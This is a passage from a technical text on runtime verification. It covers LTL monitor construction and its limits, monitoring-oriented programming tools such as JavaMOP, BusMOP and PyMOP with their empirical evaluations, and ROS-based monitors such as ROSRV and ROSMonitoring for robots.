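4. Make both automata deterministic. A Büchi automaton may offer several arrows for the same step, so the deterministic version keeps track of the whole set of states that the original could be in.
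5. Run the two side by side, as a single machine called their product. If the automaton for the formula has no live state left, the verdict is "violated". If the automaton for the negation has none left, it is "satisfied". While both have live states, it is "undecided".
6. Merge states that always lead to the same verdicts.

If the guard closes before the arm moves, the automaton for the negated formula has no available transition, so the monitor outputs "satisfied". If the arm moves first, the automaton for the formula itself has no available transition, and the monitor outputs "violated". The product has four states, which merge into three, one for each verdict. For the lift without a deadline, both automata always have a live state, so merging leaves a single state, with the output "undecided".

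In the worst case, step 2 makes the automaton exponentially larger than the formula and step 4 causes a second exponential increase, so a formula of length n can lead to about 2^(2^n) states. By this estimate, the guard formula, which has four symbols, could lead to 65,536 states, and a formula with five symbols could lead to more than four billion. A better construction cannot always avoid this growth, because for some formulas even the smallest deterministic monitor has doubly exponential size.

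In practice, monitors are usually small. Bauer and colleagues tested their method on 97 usable LTL formulas from a published collection of specifications from real projects. Of these, 54 were monitorable, and the number of states in their monitors was roughly the same as the length of the formulas. Most requirements people write depend on only a few facts about the past, such as whether the guard has closed yet, and merging removes every distinction that no longer affects the verdict. Bauer and colleagues caution that the small sizes are due to these formulas, not the method. For harder cases, they build the deterministic machine piece by piece during the run, which saves memory but takes more computation at each step.

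The other 43 formulas produced monitors with a single "undecided" state. Over 40% of the requirements in a collection drawn from practice were therefore useless for monitoring as written. The collection was meant for specifying systems in general, but a team that reuses its design requirements as monitors can expect to rewrite many of them.

Some tools rewrite the formula after each step into what the rest of the run must satisfy, instead of using automata. Amjad and colleagues proved that this technique gives the right verdicts, provided that the tool can simplify formulas well enough. For example, G (p ∨ F false) means the same as G p, since "false" never becomes true. But if p fails and the tool doesn't simplify F false to false, it keeps reporting "undecided" even though the run has already violated the formula.

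### Undecidable, unobservable or too late

A monitor may fail to warn anyone for three reasons that are easy to confuse, and each needs a different repair.

Better sensors or a faster computer would not help with the lift formula, because the obstacle is the requirement itself. The engineers can add a deadline or give the monitor some knowledge of the system. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019) point out that some knowledge is almost always available, for example from models made during design. Suppose the lift's documentation guarantees that after reporting a breakdown, the lift never moves again in the same run. A monitor with this information can report a violation as soon as a breakdown leaves a call unanswered, though the verdict may be wrong if the documentation is wrong.

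In other cases the requirement is easy to decide but the monitor can't see the event that matters. "The brake never develops a fault" is a simple safety property, but the robot may have no sensor for brake faults. Whether a monitor can infer the fault then depends on what else it sees. Bollig's notes contain four small systems that illustrate this, and they translate readily to a brake controller that sends an "OK" pulse at every step:

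- If the pulses continue unchanged after a fault, no monitor can ever detect it.
- If the controller sends a warning exactly two steps after a fault, and at no other time, the monitor can infer the fault with a delay of two steps.
- If the pulse is missing at the step when the fault occurs, the monitor can infer the fault at once, but only if it counts the steps itself. From the messages alone, it would see an unbroken series of pulses.
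- If the warning always follows a fault but may take any number of steps, the monitor will detect every fault eventually, with no limit on how long that takes.

If a monitor cannot observe an event, it needs a new sensor or a model that reliably links that event to ones it can observe. Monitorability in this wider sense depends on the formula, the system and the observer.

In the last of the four cases, the verdict is certain to come, but perhaps after the robot has hit someone. The monitoring software can also delay a verdict. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone whose battery reports its charge on one channel, while a supervising program reports "healthy", "warning" or "critical" on another. Messages on different channels can arrive out of order, so a "critical" status may reach the monitor before the low reading that caused it. A monitor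 that compared them on arrival could report a mismatch that never happened. The paper's tool therefore holds each message until at least one is waiting from every channel, and then releases the earliest. This restores the order, but each message has to wait for the slowest channel. If the battery reported once every ten seconds, a status message could wait almost that long before the monitor processed it.

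### Gaps and doubtful events

So far we have assumed that the monitor receives every event the instrumentation was meant to record, but networks lose messages, and a busy computer may skip some monitoring to keep up with its main work. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013) deals with gaps that engineers create on purpose by switching the monitor off whenever it has used up its share of computing time.

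A monitor that treats a trace with such gaps as complete can report false violations or miss real ones. Suppose the monitor sees the pharmacy arm still and the guard open, misses a few steps, and then sees the arm moving. It reports a violation, although the guard may have closed and reopened during the gap. If instead the arm moves briefly during the gap and the guard closes afterwards, the monitor sees only a still arm and then a closed guard, and it reports "satisfied" for a run that broke the rule.

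The sound approach is to track every state the monitor could be in after the gap. It could be in any of its three states, because the guard may have closed first, the arm may have moved first, or nothing may have happened. If the arm then moves with the guard open, that is a violation if nothing happened during the gap, but not if the guard had already closed first. The monitor can never again reach a definite verdict on this run. Gaps are less of a problem for G (moving → closed). A gap may hide a violation, but if the monitor later sees the arm moving with the guard open, the requirement has certainly been violated, whatever happened earlier. Engineers who expect gaps therefore have a reason to prefer requirements that a single later observation can settle.

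Knowing how events go missing narrows down what could have happened. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) shows how to build monitors for a stated model of the losses, such as one in which events disappear or arrive in the wrong order. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) mentions an algorithm that determines in advance whether an LTL formula can still be monitored soundly when events go missing for a while.

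Bartocci and colleagues describe another approach, which is to learn a statistical model of the system, use it to fill gaps in the observations, and calculate the probability that the run satisfies the requirement. A monitor might then report a 97% chance that the guard had closed. That figure is only as good as the model, and rare faults are especially easy to miss because a model learned mostly from normal runs will tend to fill a gap with normal behaviour.

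Events can also be ambiguous, which *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) treats as a separate problem from missing events. A worn switch on the guard might give the same signal for "closed" and "almost closed". The trace then has no gaps, but the monitor still has to consider both readings, and it can give a definite verdict only if both lead to the same one.

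### One run and all the others

A "satisfied" verdict applies only to the run the monitor observed, but a single violation proves that the system can break the rule. It doesn't show how often the system will do so.

Some requirements, called hyperproperties, concern sets of runs rather than single runs. Suppose the hospital wants the order of the robot's deliveries to reveal nothing about which patients receive a certain drug. The robot violates this requirement if it changes the order between two rounds whose conditions differ only in who receives the drug. Any single round is compatible with the requirement, so a monitor needs the traces of at least two rounds to detect a violation.

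## Monitoring-oriented programming

Monitoring-oriented programming (MOP) makes the response to a monitor's verdict part of the program, whereas a monitor that only reports verdicts leaves the response to somebody else. The programmer writes a specification alongside the code it concerns and adds a handler, which is code that runs when the monitor detects that the specification is violated or satisfied. A tool then generates the monitor and inserts it into the program with the handler.

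Feng Chen and Grigore Roşu introduced monitoring-oriented programming (MOP) at the Runtime Verification workshop in 2003. In 2004, Chen, D'Amorim and Roşu described a more developed version, with a prototype for Java programs, in *A Formal Monitoring-based Framework for Software Development and Analysis*. They hold that specification and implementation should together form one system. If a specification exists only as a document, the program can diverge from it unnoticed. In MOP, the specification runs with the program, which can react when it violates the specification.

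Chen and colleagues also describe MOP as a lightweight formal method, which avoids proving a program correct in advance "by not letting it go wrong at runtime". This claim is too strong, since a monitor may report a violation too late for any handler to help.

### Assertions, contracts and aspects

Programmers already had several ways to put checks into code. The simplest is an assertion, a condition that the program tests when it reaches a certain line, such as "the speed is at most 0.8 metres a second". An assertion tests only the program's current state. To check that the hospital's delivery robot has tested its brakes before it moves, the programmer would have to add a variable to record the test, then update and read it in all the right places. A MOP tool generates this code from a formula such as ¬moving U tested.

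Design by contract, best known from the programming language Eiffel, attaches assertions to the parts of a program. A function has preconditions, which its caller must meet, and postconditions, which the function itself must meet. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a function that squares a number must return the number times itself and leave a certain stored value unchanged. MOP can treat such contracts as a special case, which the group demonstrated by adding support for Jass, a contract language for Java. MOP specifications can also cover the order of events over a whole run, and the monitor can run outside the program, which no contract tool offered at the time.

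Aspect-oriented programming lets programmers write code once that they would otherwise have to scatter over a whole program, such as logging. They put the code in a module called an aspect and state where it should run, for example after every call that adds an item to a list. A tool then inserts it in all those places. JavaMOP, the version of MOP for Java, uses an aspect-oriented tool called AspectJ for its instrumentation. A programmer using aspects alone writes the checking code by hand, while a MOP tool derives it from the specification. According to *An Overview of the MOP Runtime Verification Framework* (Meredith, Jin and colleagues, 2011), even a short specification turns into several hundred lines of AspectJ code.

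### Logic plug-ins

MOP lets programmers write requirements in more than one formal language. Temporal logic suits some requirements, and regular expressions, which describe patterns of events, suit others. Some requirements need a context-free grammar, which can express nesting to any depth. One such requirement is that a program release its locks in the reverse of the order it acquired them, however many it holds. A monitor with a fixed number of states can't check this rule because it can't keep track of an unlimited number of locks. Meredith and colleagues compared their framework with more than a dozen other monitoring systems and found that no two used exactly the same formal language, which strengthened their belief that no single language is best for everything.

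In monitoring-oriented programming (MOP), each formal language comes as a separate module, called a logic plug-in. It takes a specification and returns the variables that hold the monitor's state, their starting values, the code to run at each step, and the conditions for success and failure. One half of the plug-in produces this output in a notation that doesn't depend on the programming language, and the other half translates it into Java or another language. The first half can serve several programming languages, and the mathematician who writes it doesn't need to know Java. Other tools apply MOP to hardware (BusMOP), robots (ROSRV) and Python programs (PyMOP).

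### A monitor for a traffic light

Chen and colleagues illustrate the process with a program that controls a traffic light. Once the light is green, it must not turn red until it has turned yellow:

G (green → (¬red U yellow))

From this formula, the plug-in for temporal logic generates a monitor with two working states and a third for "violated":

- **State 1, nothing pending.** If the light is green, go to state 2. Otherwise stay in state 1.
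- **State 2, waiting for yellow.** If the light is yellow, go to state 1. If it is red, the verdict is "violated". If it is still green, stay in state 2.

Suppose the monitor receives green, green, yellow, red. It starts in state 1, moves to state 2 at the first green, stays there at the second, and returns to state 1 at yellow. It stays in state 1 at red, because red is allowed after yellow. If it instead receives green and then red, it moves to state 2 and then to "violated", and the handler runs. The handler might set all the lights at the crossing to flashing yellow.

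The generated code has no transition out of the "violated" state, so the handler runs again every time the program reaches the monitor, unless the handler resets the monitor's state. Later versions of JavaMOP include a command for this.

A light that stays green for ever also violates the formula, but the monitor can't detect this, for the same reason that the pharmacy arm's monitor can't detect a guard that never closes. Chen and colleagues call the formula a safety property, but it isn't one by the usual definition, because this violation has no bad prefix. As with the hospital lift, adding a deadline solves the problem, such as a rule that green may last at most 90 seconds.

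The monitor can also miss events because of where the specification is placed. In this example, the monitor reads the light's colour only when the program reaches the point where the programmer put the specification. If yellow lasts three seconds and the program reaches that point every five seconds, the monitor may read green and then red, and report a violation that never happened. The programmer can instead attach a specification to a function, or to a class of objects so that the monitor checks it whenever one of them changes. The 2004 prototype supported this only partly. It checked such specifications at the beginning and end of functions, and Chen and colleagues admit that this could miss violations in critical systems.

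### A handler that supplies a missing step

A handler can do more than report or repair an error. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a program must authenticate its user before it accesses a protected resource. The specification is a regular expression that matches the forbidden behaviour, in which access to the resource starts before any authentication has ended. If the monitor finds this pattern, its handler calls the authentication function.

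This is a validation handler, which runs when the trace matches the specification, whereas a violation handler runs when the trace violates it. MOP offers both because it is often easier to specify what must not happen than what must happen.

In this design, the programmer could leave out the login step and rely on the monitor to add it, so the specification would supply part of the program's normal behaviour. The protection still depends on how the authentication function handles failure. If the function returned after a wrong password, the program would continue and open the resource. The theory of enforcement examines more generally which specifications a monitor can uphold by intervening.

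### Where and when the monitor runs

By default, a MOP monitor is inline, meaning its code runs inside the program it checks. This is fast, because the program doesn't have to send events anywhere and the compiler can optimise both together. But if the program freezes, so does the monitor. An outline monitor runs as a separate process, possibly on another computer, and can serve several programs at once, but sending events to it takes time. For the hospital robot, only an outline monitor with its own clock could detect that the steering computer had frozen after *person near*.

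This choice is independent of whether the monitor works online or offline. In an inline, offline arrangement, for example, the inserted code only writes a log for later analysis. Handlers meant to change the program's behaviour need online monitoring.

An online monitor can be synchronous, so that the program waits for it, or asynchronous. Chen and colleagues point out that this choice affects how hard the monitor is to generate as well as how fast it runs. For example, the formula X p ∧ X ¬p is contradictory because it requires p to be both true and false at the next step. A synchronous monitor must report the violation immediately, so it has to determine that no continuation could satisfy the formula, which takes a lot of computation for most logics. An asynchronous monitor can wait one more step, when the formula becomes p ∧ ¬p, which a simple rule of logic reduces to false. This delay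 is acceptable for logging but may be too long for a handler meant to prevent an accident.

### One rule for many objects

The same rule may apply to thousands of objects in a large program. Meredith and colleagues explain how JavaMOP handles this with a specification called SafeEnum. In Java, a Vector is a resizable list, and an Enumeration steps through its elements one at a time. If the program changes the Vector in the meantime, the Enumeration may give unpredictable results, and Java doesn't warn the programmer. SafeEnum forbids using an Enumeration if its Vector has changed since the Enumeration was created.

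The specification has three events: *updateV* (the program changes a Vector), *createE* (it creates an Enumeration from a Vector) and *useE* (it uses an Enumeration). The monitor has three working states:

- **Start.** *updateV* changes nothing, and *createE* leads to "created".
- **Created.** *useE* changes nothing, and *updateV* leads to "outdated".
- **Outdated.** Further *updateV* events change nothing.

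Any other event is a failure. *useE* therefore fails in "outdated", as intended, but it also fails in "start", where no Enumeration exists yet.

Suppose a program has two Vectors, v1 and v2, and one Enumeration, e1. The trace is

updateV(v1), createE(v1, e1), updateV(v2), useE(e1).

The program's behavior is correct because it didn't change v1 after creating e1 from it. But a single monitor that ignored the object names would detect an update between the creation and the use, and would report a failure.

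JavaMOP avoids this through parametric trace slicing, which gives each combination of objects its own shorter trace, called a slice. An event belongs to a combination's slice if the combination includes every object that the event names. The tool then removes the object names and checks each slice with an ordinary monitor, so the logic plug-ins don't need to handle objects.

| Objects | Slice | Monitor's result |
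|---|---|---|
| v1 | updateV | no failure |
| v2 | updateV | no failure |
| e1 | useE | failure |
| v1 and e1 | updateV, createE, useE | no failure |
| v2 and e1 | updateV, useE | failure |

The slice for v1 and e1 gives the right answer, but two other slices produce false alarms. The slice for e1 alone produces one because it lacks the creation event, which also names v1. JavaMOP's "full-binding" option removes this false alarm by accepting verdicts only from combinations that contain both a Vector and an Enumeration.

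The slice for v2 and e1 contains both kinds of object, so full-binding accepts its verdict. Its monitor stays in "start" at *updateV* and then fails at *useE* because the slice has no createE event. A second option, "connected", removes this false alarm by accepting a verdict only if events in the trace have linked the objects in the combination. The event createE(v1, e1) links v1 and e1, but no event links v2 and e1. If the program had changed v1 instead of v2 at the third step, the slice for v1 and e1 would have been updateV, createE, updateV, useE. Both filters would accept that verdict, which is a real violation.

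The general algorithm can't safely skip creating a monitor for v2 and e1. It has no information about what *createE* means, so it can't rule out a later event that links the two objects, and handling that event would require their history.

The number of combinations can grow quickly. A hospital with 20 robots and six lifts would have 120 pairs to monitor, but Meredith and colleagues observed millions of combinations in some of their Java programs. JavaMOP limits the work in three ways. The programmer can specify that only certain events start a new monitor. The tool can analyse the specification to find which objects must have appeared together before a verdict of interest is possible, and skip combinations that can never produce one. Finally, Java can delete monitors from memory when the program no longer uses their objects.

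### What monitoring costs

In the summer of 2009, the JavaMOP group measured the overhead of monitoring on 11 programs from DaCapo, a standard set of Java benchmarks. They checked five rules, most of them about changing or sharing a collection while stepping through it. They chose rules that apply to most of the programs and cause large overheads, so the measurements are a stress test. Meredith and colleagues report that monitoring slowed the program by more than 10% in only 7 of 66 cases, but their table of results lists 55 cases, of which 8 exceed 10%.

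All eight cases come from two of the programs, bloat and pmd. Four of the five rules caused overheads between 660% and 935% on bloat. At 935%, a task that normally takes one minute takes 10 minutes and 21 seconds. The 935% result was still an improvement, because the previous version of the algorithm had run out of memory on the same test.

A faster monitoring tool can also use more memory. *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* (2011) describes a test in which the program bloat needed 4.9 megabytes without monitoring. JavaMOP raised this to 147 megabytes and added 569% to the running time. Tracematches, a competing tool, needed only 7.7 megabytes but made the program about 192 times slower.

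Even if monitoring adds little overhead to most programs, it may slow a particular robot's controller a lot. Suppose the hospital robot's computer normally needs 0.05 seconds to process a *person near* report and send the stop command. If an inline, synchronous monitor added 935% to this time, the computer would take 0.52 seconds and the robot would miss its 0.3-second deadline. Engineers therefore need to measure the worst delay on the robot's own software, with the actual specifications.

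### Monitoring in hardware

BusMOP avoids slowing the processor by running the monitor on separate hardware. It turns a specification into a circuit on a configurable chip, which sits on its own card. The chip observes every read and write on the PCI bus, the shared wires through which a computer's processor, memory and plug-in cards exchange data. According to Meredith and colleagues, this causes no overhead unless a handler has to use the bus.

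Only specifications whose monitors have a guaranteed response time are suitable. BusMOP therefore excludes context-free grammars, whose monitors can take an unlimited time to process an event.

The group tested BusMOP on a card that turns electrical signals into numbers, up to 450,000 times a second. One of the card's counters sets the pace of the conversions. Programs are not supposed to change this counter while it is running, but the card's Linux software allowed any user to do so. In one BusMOP specification, the correct order is to disable the counter, change its settings and then enable it again. If a program breaks this order, the handler restores the old settings.

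A handler starts within four clock cycles of the event that triggers it. That is fast enough to act before a faulty card can begin another transaction, but the monitor cannot undo the transaction it has just detected. It can restore the counter's settings because it has stored a copy of them. If a faulty card overwrites part of the computer's main memory, BusMOP can disconnect the card, but the overwritten data are lost. Similarly, a monitor could send a robot's motors a correct command immediately after a wrong one, but the motors would already have received the wrong one. To block a transaction, the monitor would have to sit between the card and the bus and check each transaction before passing it on. Meredith and colleagues were working on such a device and expected it to add some delay.

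### What monitoring finds in Java programs

Most early research on MOP focused on making monitors faster and took the quality of the specifications for granted. *How Good are the Specs?* (Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues, 2016) instead examined how many real bugs existing specifications could find, using JavaMOP to monitor the tests of 200 open-source projects. All these tests passed without monitoring, so any bugs the monitors found were ones the tests had missed.

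The specifications described the correct use of Java's standard library. Researchers had written 182 of them by hand, mostly by searching the official documentation for sentences with words such as "must" and "should". A program had extracted another 17 from recorded runs, on the assumption that frequent patterns are probably correct.

*How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, a later, extended version of the study by Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues, gives the full results. The team reported 95 bugs to the projects' developers, who accepted 76, rejected three and had not yet answered the other 16. One of the bugs was in TestNG, a widely used testing tool. Its code stepped through a shared list without first locking it, so another part of the program could have changed the list at the same time. Java's documentation calls the lock "imperative", and the developers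 accepted a fix that added it.

However, most of the violations were false alarms. The team inspected 652 violations of the handwritten specifications and found that 82.8% did not indicate a bug. For the automatically extracted specifications, the false-alarm rate was 97.9% in a random sample of 200 violations. Only 11 of the 182 handwritten specifications and 3 of the 17 extracted ones helped find a bug.

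The figure of 82.8% makes the full set of handwritten specifications look better than it is. The team didn't inspect violations of 21 specifications that it judged broken, bound to give false alarms or unable to find real bugs, and these 21 accounted for most of the more than 5,000 violations. The 110 violations that pointed to bugs were about 2% of the total.

Monitoring all 182 specifications made the tests take 4.3 times as long on average, but the tests were short, so this added only 12.5 seconds per project. The manual work took much longer. Each of the two initial reviewers spent between 4 and 54 minutes on a violation. The team estimates that inspecting the violations and preparing the reports took more than 1,200 hours, or about 16 hours for each bug that the developers accepted.

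Three years after the first experiment, the team repeated it on 18 larger and better-tested projects, without the 21 rejected specifications. This time it inspected all 742 violations, and 86% were false alarms. Again, only 11 specifications found any bugs. The small or poorly maintained projects in the first sample therefore don't seem to explain the result.

### Python programs and repeated testing

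In the newest large study, *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation*, Shen, Yaseen and colleagues (2025) built PyMOP and ran it on 290,133 tests from 1,463 Python projects. They wrote 73 specifications for Python and some widely used libraries, including machine learning and scientific computing libraries.

One specification concerns a security hole that arises when a program checks whether it may read a file and then opens it in a separate step. Between the two steps, an attacker can replace the file. PyMOP found this pattern in the popular database tool mycli, in a function that reads passwords from a file. The developers accepted a fix that opens the file directly and handles any error. Trace slicing is necessary here too, because checking one file and then opening a different one is harmless.

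The team inspected 240 distinct violations and classified 121 (50.4%) as bugs. Another 42.9% were false alarms, and the rest were too difficult to judge. Of the 93 bugs the team reported, developers had confirmed or fixed 44 and rejected 12.

The false-alarm rate is about half that of the Java study, but the two are hard to compare. The team chose 240 violations from several thousand to find bugs that developers would confirm, so the rate among the others may be higher. The study also uses "bug" broadly. Of the 93 reports, 37 concerned programs that searched a list where another data structure would have been faster, and 20 concerned random-number generators without a fixed starting value, which makes results hard to reproduce. These two rules account for more than half of the reports that developers accepted. Such improvements are useful, but they provide little evidence about whether MOP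 would prevent dangerous failures.

The study also shows that the number of violations found depends heavily on instrumentation, the way events are made visible to the monitor. The simplest of PyMOP's several methods, which replaces Python functions with monitored versions while the program runs, revealed 742 violations. A variant that also reaches the parts of Python written in C revealed 5,813 with the same tests and specifications. A low number of violations can therefore mean that the monitor received few of the relevant events.

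Many development teams run their tests automatically after every change to the code, a practice known as continuous integration. The overhead of monitoring then recurs with each change, and a team can accept a few extra seconds each time but not several hours. With PyMOP's most efficient algorithm, the tests took on average 12.3 times as long as without monitoring, with a median of 5.8 times and a maximum of 849 times. The largest absolute overhead was 3.7 hours.

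Legunsen and colleagues suggest checking only the specifications that a change could affect. In their measurements, average overhead fell from 330% to 129% when they monitored 42 specifications instead of 182.

### When the specification is wrong

Chen and colleagues present MOP as a way to improve software quality, partly because generated monitors avoid the mistakes of handwritten ones. But a generated monitor still reproduces every mistake in the specification, and the Java and Python studies suggest that such mistakes are common.

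Shen and colleagues traced all 103 of their false alarms to three causes. Some rules didn't allow for legitimate uses. For example, a program doesn't need a fixed starting value for its random numbers if nobody has to reproduce the results. Other rules were too strict because the people who wrote them didn't know the subject well enough. In the remaining cases, the monitor couldn't see an important event, such as another library accessing a file.

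A false alarm during testing only wastes a developer's time, but in a finished product the handler acts on it. Suppose the hospital introduces staff badges as a second way to log in and nobody updates the authentication rule. The handler will then ask a nurse who has already used her badge to log in again, which is only a nuisance. But if a handler stops a robot whenever a rule is violated, and the rules are as unreliable as the handwritten Java specifications, about five out of six stops will be unnecessary. Staff may then start to ignore the alarms or switch the monitor off. A sudden stop can also be dangerous, for example if the robot blocks an emergency exit.

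Specifications for robots should be better than the Java ones, because a robot's safety requirements come from engineers who know the machine and its hazards, while the Java specifications describe general rules for a library that millions of programs use in different ways. But that needs testing too. A cautious team could begin with handlers that only write to a log, correct the rules that cause false alarms, and let a handler intervene only after its rule has proved reliable.

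This method works less well for rules about rare dangers. A library rule that finds no bugs in 200 projects is probably not worth keeping, but a rule that a robot's arm must not move with the guard open may go unviolated for years and still be the most important one in the system. Engineers can test such a rule by deliberately violating it, as the BusMOP group did when it inserted faults into the card's software to check every specification it had written.

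A missing or overly permissive specification is harder to notice than one that causes false alarms, because it produces no alarm at all. Neither the Java study nor the Python study measured how many bugs the monitors missed, and neither compared failures in use between programs with and without monitors and handlers. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Chen and colleagues made, which is that MOP finds real bugs that ordinary tests overlook when people put enough effort into sorting the results.

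## Monitors for robots

BusMOP could undo a wrong command to a hardware card but could not block it, because its monitor only read the bus traffic. The software in many robots consists of separate programs that exchange messages over a network, which makes it easier to put a monitor between them. A monitor that the messages pass through can drop or change a dangerous command before it reaches the motors, without anyone having to edit the programs.

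### The Robot Operating System

Most of this work uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source platform that has become standard for robot software. ROS supplies ready-made components and a way for them to communicate, but despite its name it is not an operating system in the usual sense. Each running program is called a node. On the hospital's delivery robot, one node might read the laser scanner, another steer, and a third control the motors.

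Nodes communicate in three ways:

- **Topics** are named channels for streams of messages. The scanner node publishes its readings on a topic, and every node that subscribes to the topic receives them.
- **Services** consist of a request and a reply. The steering node might ask a map node for the route to a ward and wait for the answer.
- **Actions** are for tasks that take time, such as driving to the ward. One node sends a goal, and another accepts or rejects it, reports progress and finally returns a result. The first node can cancel the goal along the way.

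In ROS 1, the original version, a central node called the master helps the other nodes find one another. The scanner node registers its topic and network address with the master. When the steering node subscribes to that topic, the master gives it the address, and the scanner node then sends its readings directly to the steering node. In ROS 2, a complete redesign, nodes find one another without a master.

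ROS 1 also has no built-in protection. Huang, Erdogan and colleagues pointed out in *ROSRV* (2014) that any node can publish on any topic, shut down another node, or replace it by registering under the same name. An attacker could substitute a false navigation node and misdirect the robot.

### Rerouting messages through a monitor

ROSRV applies monitoring-oriented programming to ROS 1. It uses the master's role as a go-between to insert monitors without changing ROS or the robot's own code:

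1. The engineers move the real master to a hidden port behind a firewall. A new node, RVMaster, listens where the other nodes expect the master to be.
2. The scanner node registers its topic and address with RVMaster, which passes the request on to the real master.
3. When the steering node subscribes to the topic, RVMaster replies with the address of a monitor instead of the scanner node's.
4. RVMaster gives the scanner node's address to the monitor, which subscribes to the readings itself.
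5. Every reading now reaches the monitor first, and the monitor can forward it, change it or drop it.

ROSRV generates the monitors as C++ code from specifications, which can use any of MOP's logic plug-ins or plain program code.

RVMaster also controls access. A configuration file lists which machines may create a node with a given name, publish on a topic, subscribe to it, or send commands such as "shut down". RVMaster rejects every request that the file doesn't allow. It identifies machines by their IP addresses because a node can claim any name.

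### The gun that must not fire at its own robot

Huang and colleagues tried ROSRV on the LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle with a paintball gun. Nothing in the vehicle's software or in ROS prevented it from shooting itself. Their rule uses a flag that starts as "false" and two kinds of message:

- When a message reports the gun's tilt, the monitor sets the flag to "true" if the tilt is above −0.45 and to "false" otherwise. At −0.45 or below, which is about 26 degrees down if the unit is radians, the rule assumes that the gun may be pointing at the vehicle.
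- When a fire command arrives, the monitor drops it if the flag is "false" and forwards it if the flag is "true".

In a demonstration, the monitor blocked the shot when the gun pointed at the LandShark and allowed it when the gun pointed at the ground.

Starting the flag at "false" is sensible because the gun can't fire until the monitor has received a position. The code also fails safely if, from the start, the vehicle's driver software lists the joints in a different order. The code looks for the tilt only in the second entry of the list, so the flag would stay "false" and the gun would never fire.

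The rule is weaker once the gun is moving, because the flag reflects the last reported tilt instead of the tilt at the moment of firing. Suppose that the gun reports its tilt every 0.1 seconds and is moving down at 0.5 radians a second:

| Time (seconds) | Actual tilt | Message received | Flag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.00 | −0.410 | tilt −0.410 | true | none |
| 10.09 | −0.455 | fire | true | the monitor forwards the command |
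| 10.10 | −0.460 | tilt −0.460 | false | too late |

The LandShark has shot itself even though the monitor followed its rule. Delays make this worse. If the tilt messages take an extra 0.2 seconds to arrive, the gun moves another 0.1 radians before the flag changes. If the node that reports the tilt crashes while the flag is "true", the flag stays "true" and the monitor forwards every later fire command, wherever the gun is pointing.

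Two changes would close these gaps. First, the monitor should drop a fire command if the latest tilt measurement is more than, say, 0.3 seconds old. Second, the threshold needs a margin for how far the gun can move between the measurement and the shot. If the gun takes another 0.05 seconds to fire and never tilts faster than 0.5 radians a second, it can move up to 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 radians, so the threshold should be −0.275 instead of −0.45. This also prevents the gun from firing at some safe angles.

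### What ROSRV left unsolved

Monitoring added a few milliseconds of delay to messages on the LandShark when more than ten nodes were running. The hospital robot, moving at 0.8 metres a second, would travel 4 millimetres in 5 milliseconds, so a delay of this size would hardly matter. But the delay was measured on only one vehicle and is not a guaranteed maximum.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge three limits. The access rules rely on network addresses, so they don't stop an attacker who runs a program on a trusted machine or forges its address. All monitors run in a single process that handles all the robot's messages, which could become a bottleneck with many nodes, and the ROS master is a single point of failure. Finally, nobody had proved that the generated monitors were correct or that RVMaster ran them at the right moments. Such a proof would first need a formal model of ROS.

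### A monitor that doesn't depend on the master

ROSRV also became outdated. According to *ROSMonitoring*, by Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues, its latest version in 2020 still worked only with a ROS release that had lost support in 2014. Their tool renames topics and leaves the master unchanged. For example, if a node called *talker* publishes on the topic *chatter*, ROSMonitoring changes the launch file that starts the node so that *talker* publishes on *chatter_mon* instead. The monitor subscribes to *chatter_mon* and republishes acceptable messages on *chatter*, where the other nodes still expect them.

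This works with several ROS releases, but it protects less against attackers than RVMaster does. RVMaster handles every request to connect, whereas here any other node that publishes directly on *chatter* bypasses the monitor.

ROSMonitoring also separates the monitor from the oracle, the program that checks the specification. The monitor converts each message to a standard text format and sends it to the oracle, which returns a verdict. Engineers can switch specification languages without changing the part that handles ROS. In a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover, the oracle checked commands from a human operator and rejected speeds above 10 in a turn or above 15 in a straight line. Ferrando and colleagues chose these limits by testing the speeds at which the simulated rover rolled over.

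The separate oracle becomes a bottleneck when there are many messages. Ferrando and colleagues measured this with ten nodes, each publishing on its own topic, and a specification that every message satisfied. At 100 messages a second per node, the monitor added less than a millisecond to each message. At 500, a single monitor made the system almost four times slower and could delay messages by seconds, though always less than five. In five seconds, the hospital robot would travel four metres. Ten monitors, one for each topic, reduced the slowdown to about 9%, but checking a rule like the LandShark's requires combining messages from two topics. At still higher rates, the monitors couldn't keep up.

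### Services, message order and a new kind of deadlock

The first version of ROSMonitoring covered only topics. Version 2.0, by Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues, also covers services. The monitor intercepts each service request, and the oracle checks it against the specification. If the request breaks the specification, the monitor does not forward it to the server. The oracle checks the server's reply in the same way.

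Version 2.0 can also hold messages back to restore their order. In the test on the drone's battery software, the monitor reported false violations in every run without this feature and gave only correct verdicts with it.

However, the monitor can wait a long time for the slowest channel. The battery software sends a panel requests to change its warning lights only when the battery's status changes. The status changed at the start and then not again until the charge fell to 40%. Between those changes, the monitor received no requests for the lights, so it held back messages from the other channels.

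Reordering can also cause a deadlock. Suppose the battery software requests a change of lights and accepts no further readings until it receives a reply. If the monitor holds the request until the software accepts the next reading, each waits for the other. A monitor that can block messages can therefore stop a robot whose software would otherwise have worked, and engineers have to check for deadlocks separately. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues avoided this one by splitting the software's function in two, so that it could keep accepting readings.

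They recommend reordering for safety-critical systems in which timing is not paramount, which excludes the hospital robot's *stop* command. Reordering would not fully fix the LandShark's rule either. The monitor would process all earlier tilt messages before the fire command, but the command would have to wait for the next tilt message, and the gun could move during the wait.

### Stopping a task that has already begun

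Actions are harder to monitor because ROS 2 builds each one from three services and two topics. The services submit the goal, fetch the result and cancel the goal, while the topics carry progress reports and status updates. A monitor that treats these as five unrelated channels can't group messages by goal. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends ROSMonitoring to do this using the ID that ROS 2 gives each goal.

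How a monitor should intervene depends on whether the server has already accepted the goal. If it hasn't, the monitor sends back a rejection rather than dropping the forbidden goal, because the node that sent it would otherwise keep waiting for a reply. If the server has accepted the goal, the monitor has to send a cancellation, because blocking the progress reports would only hide them from the other node while the robot carried on.

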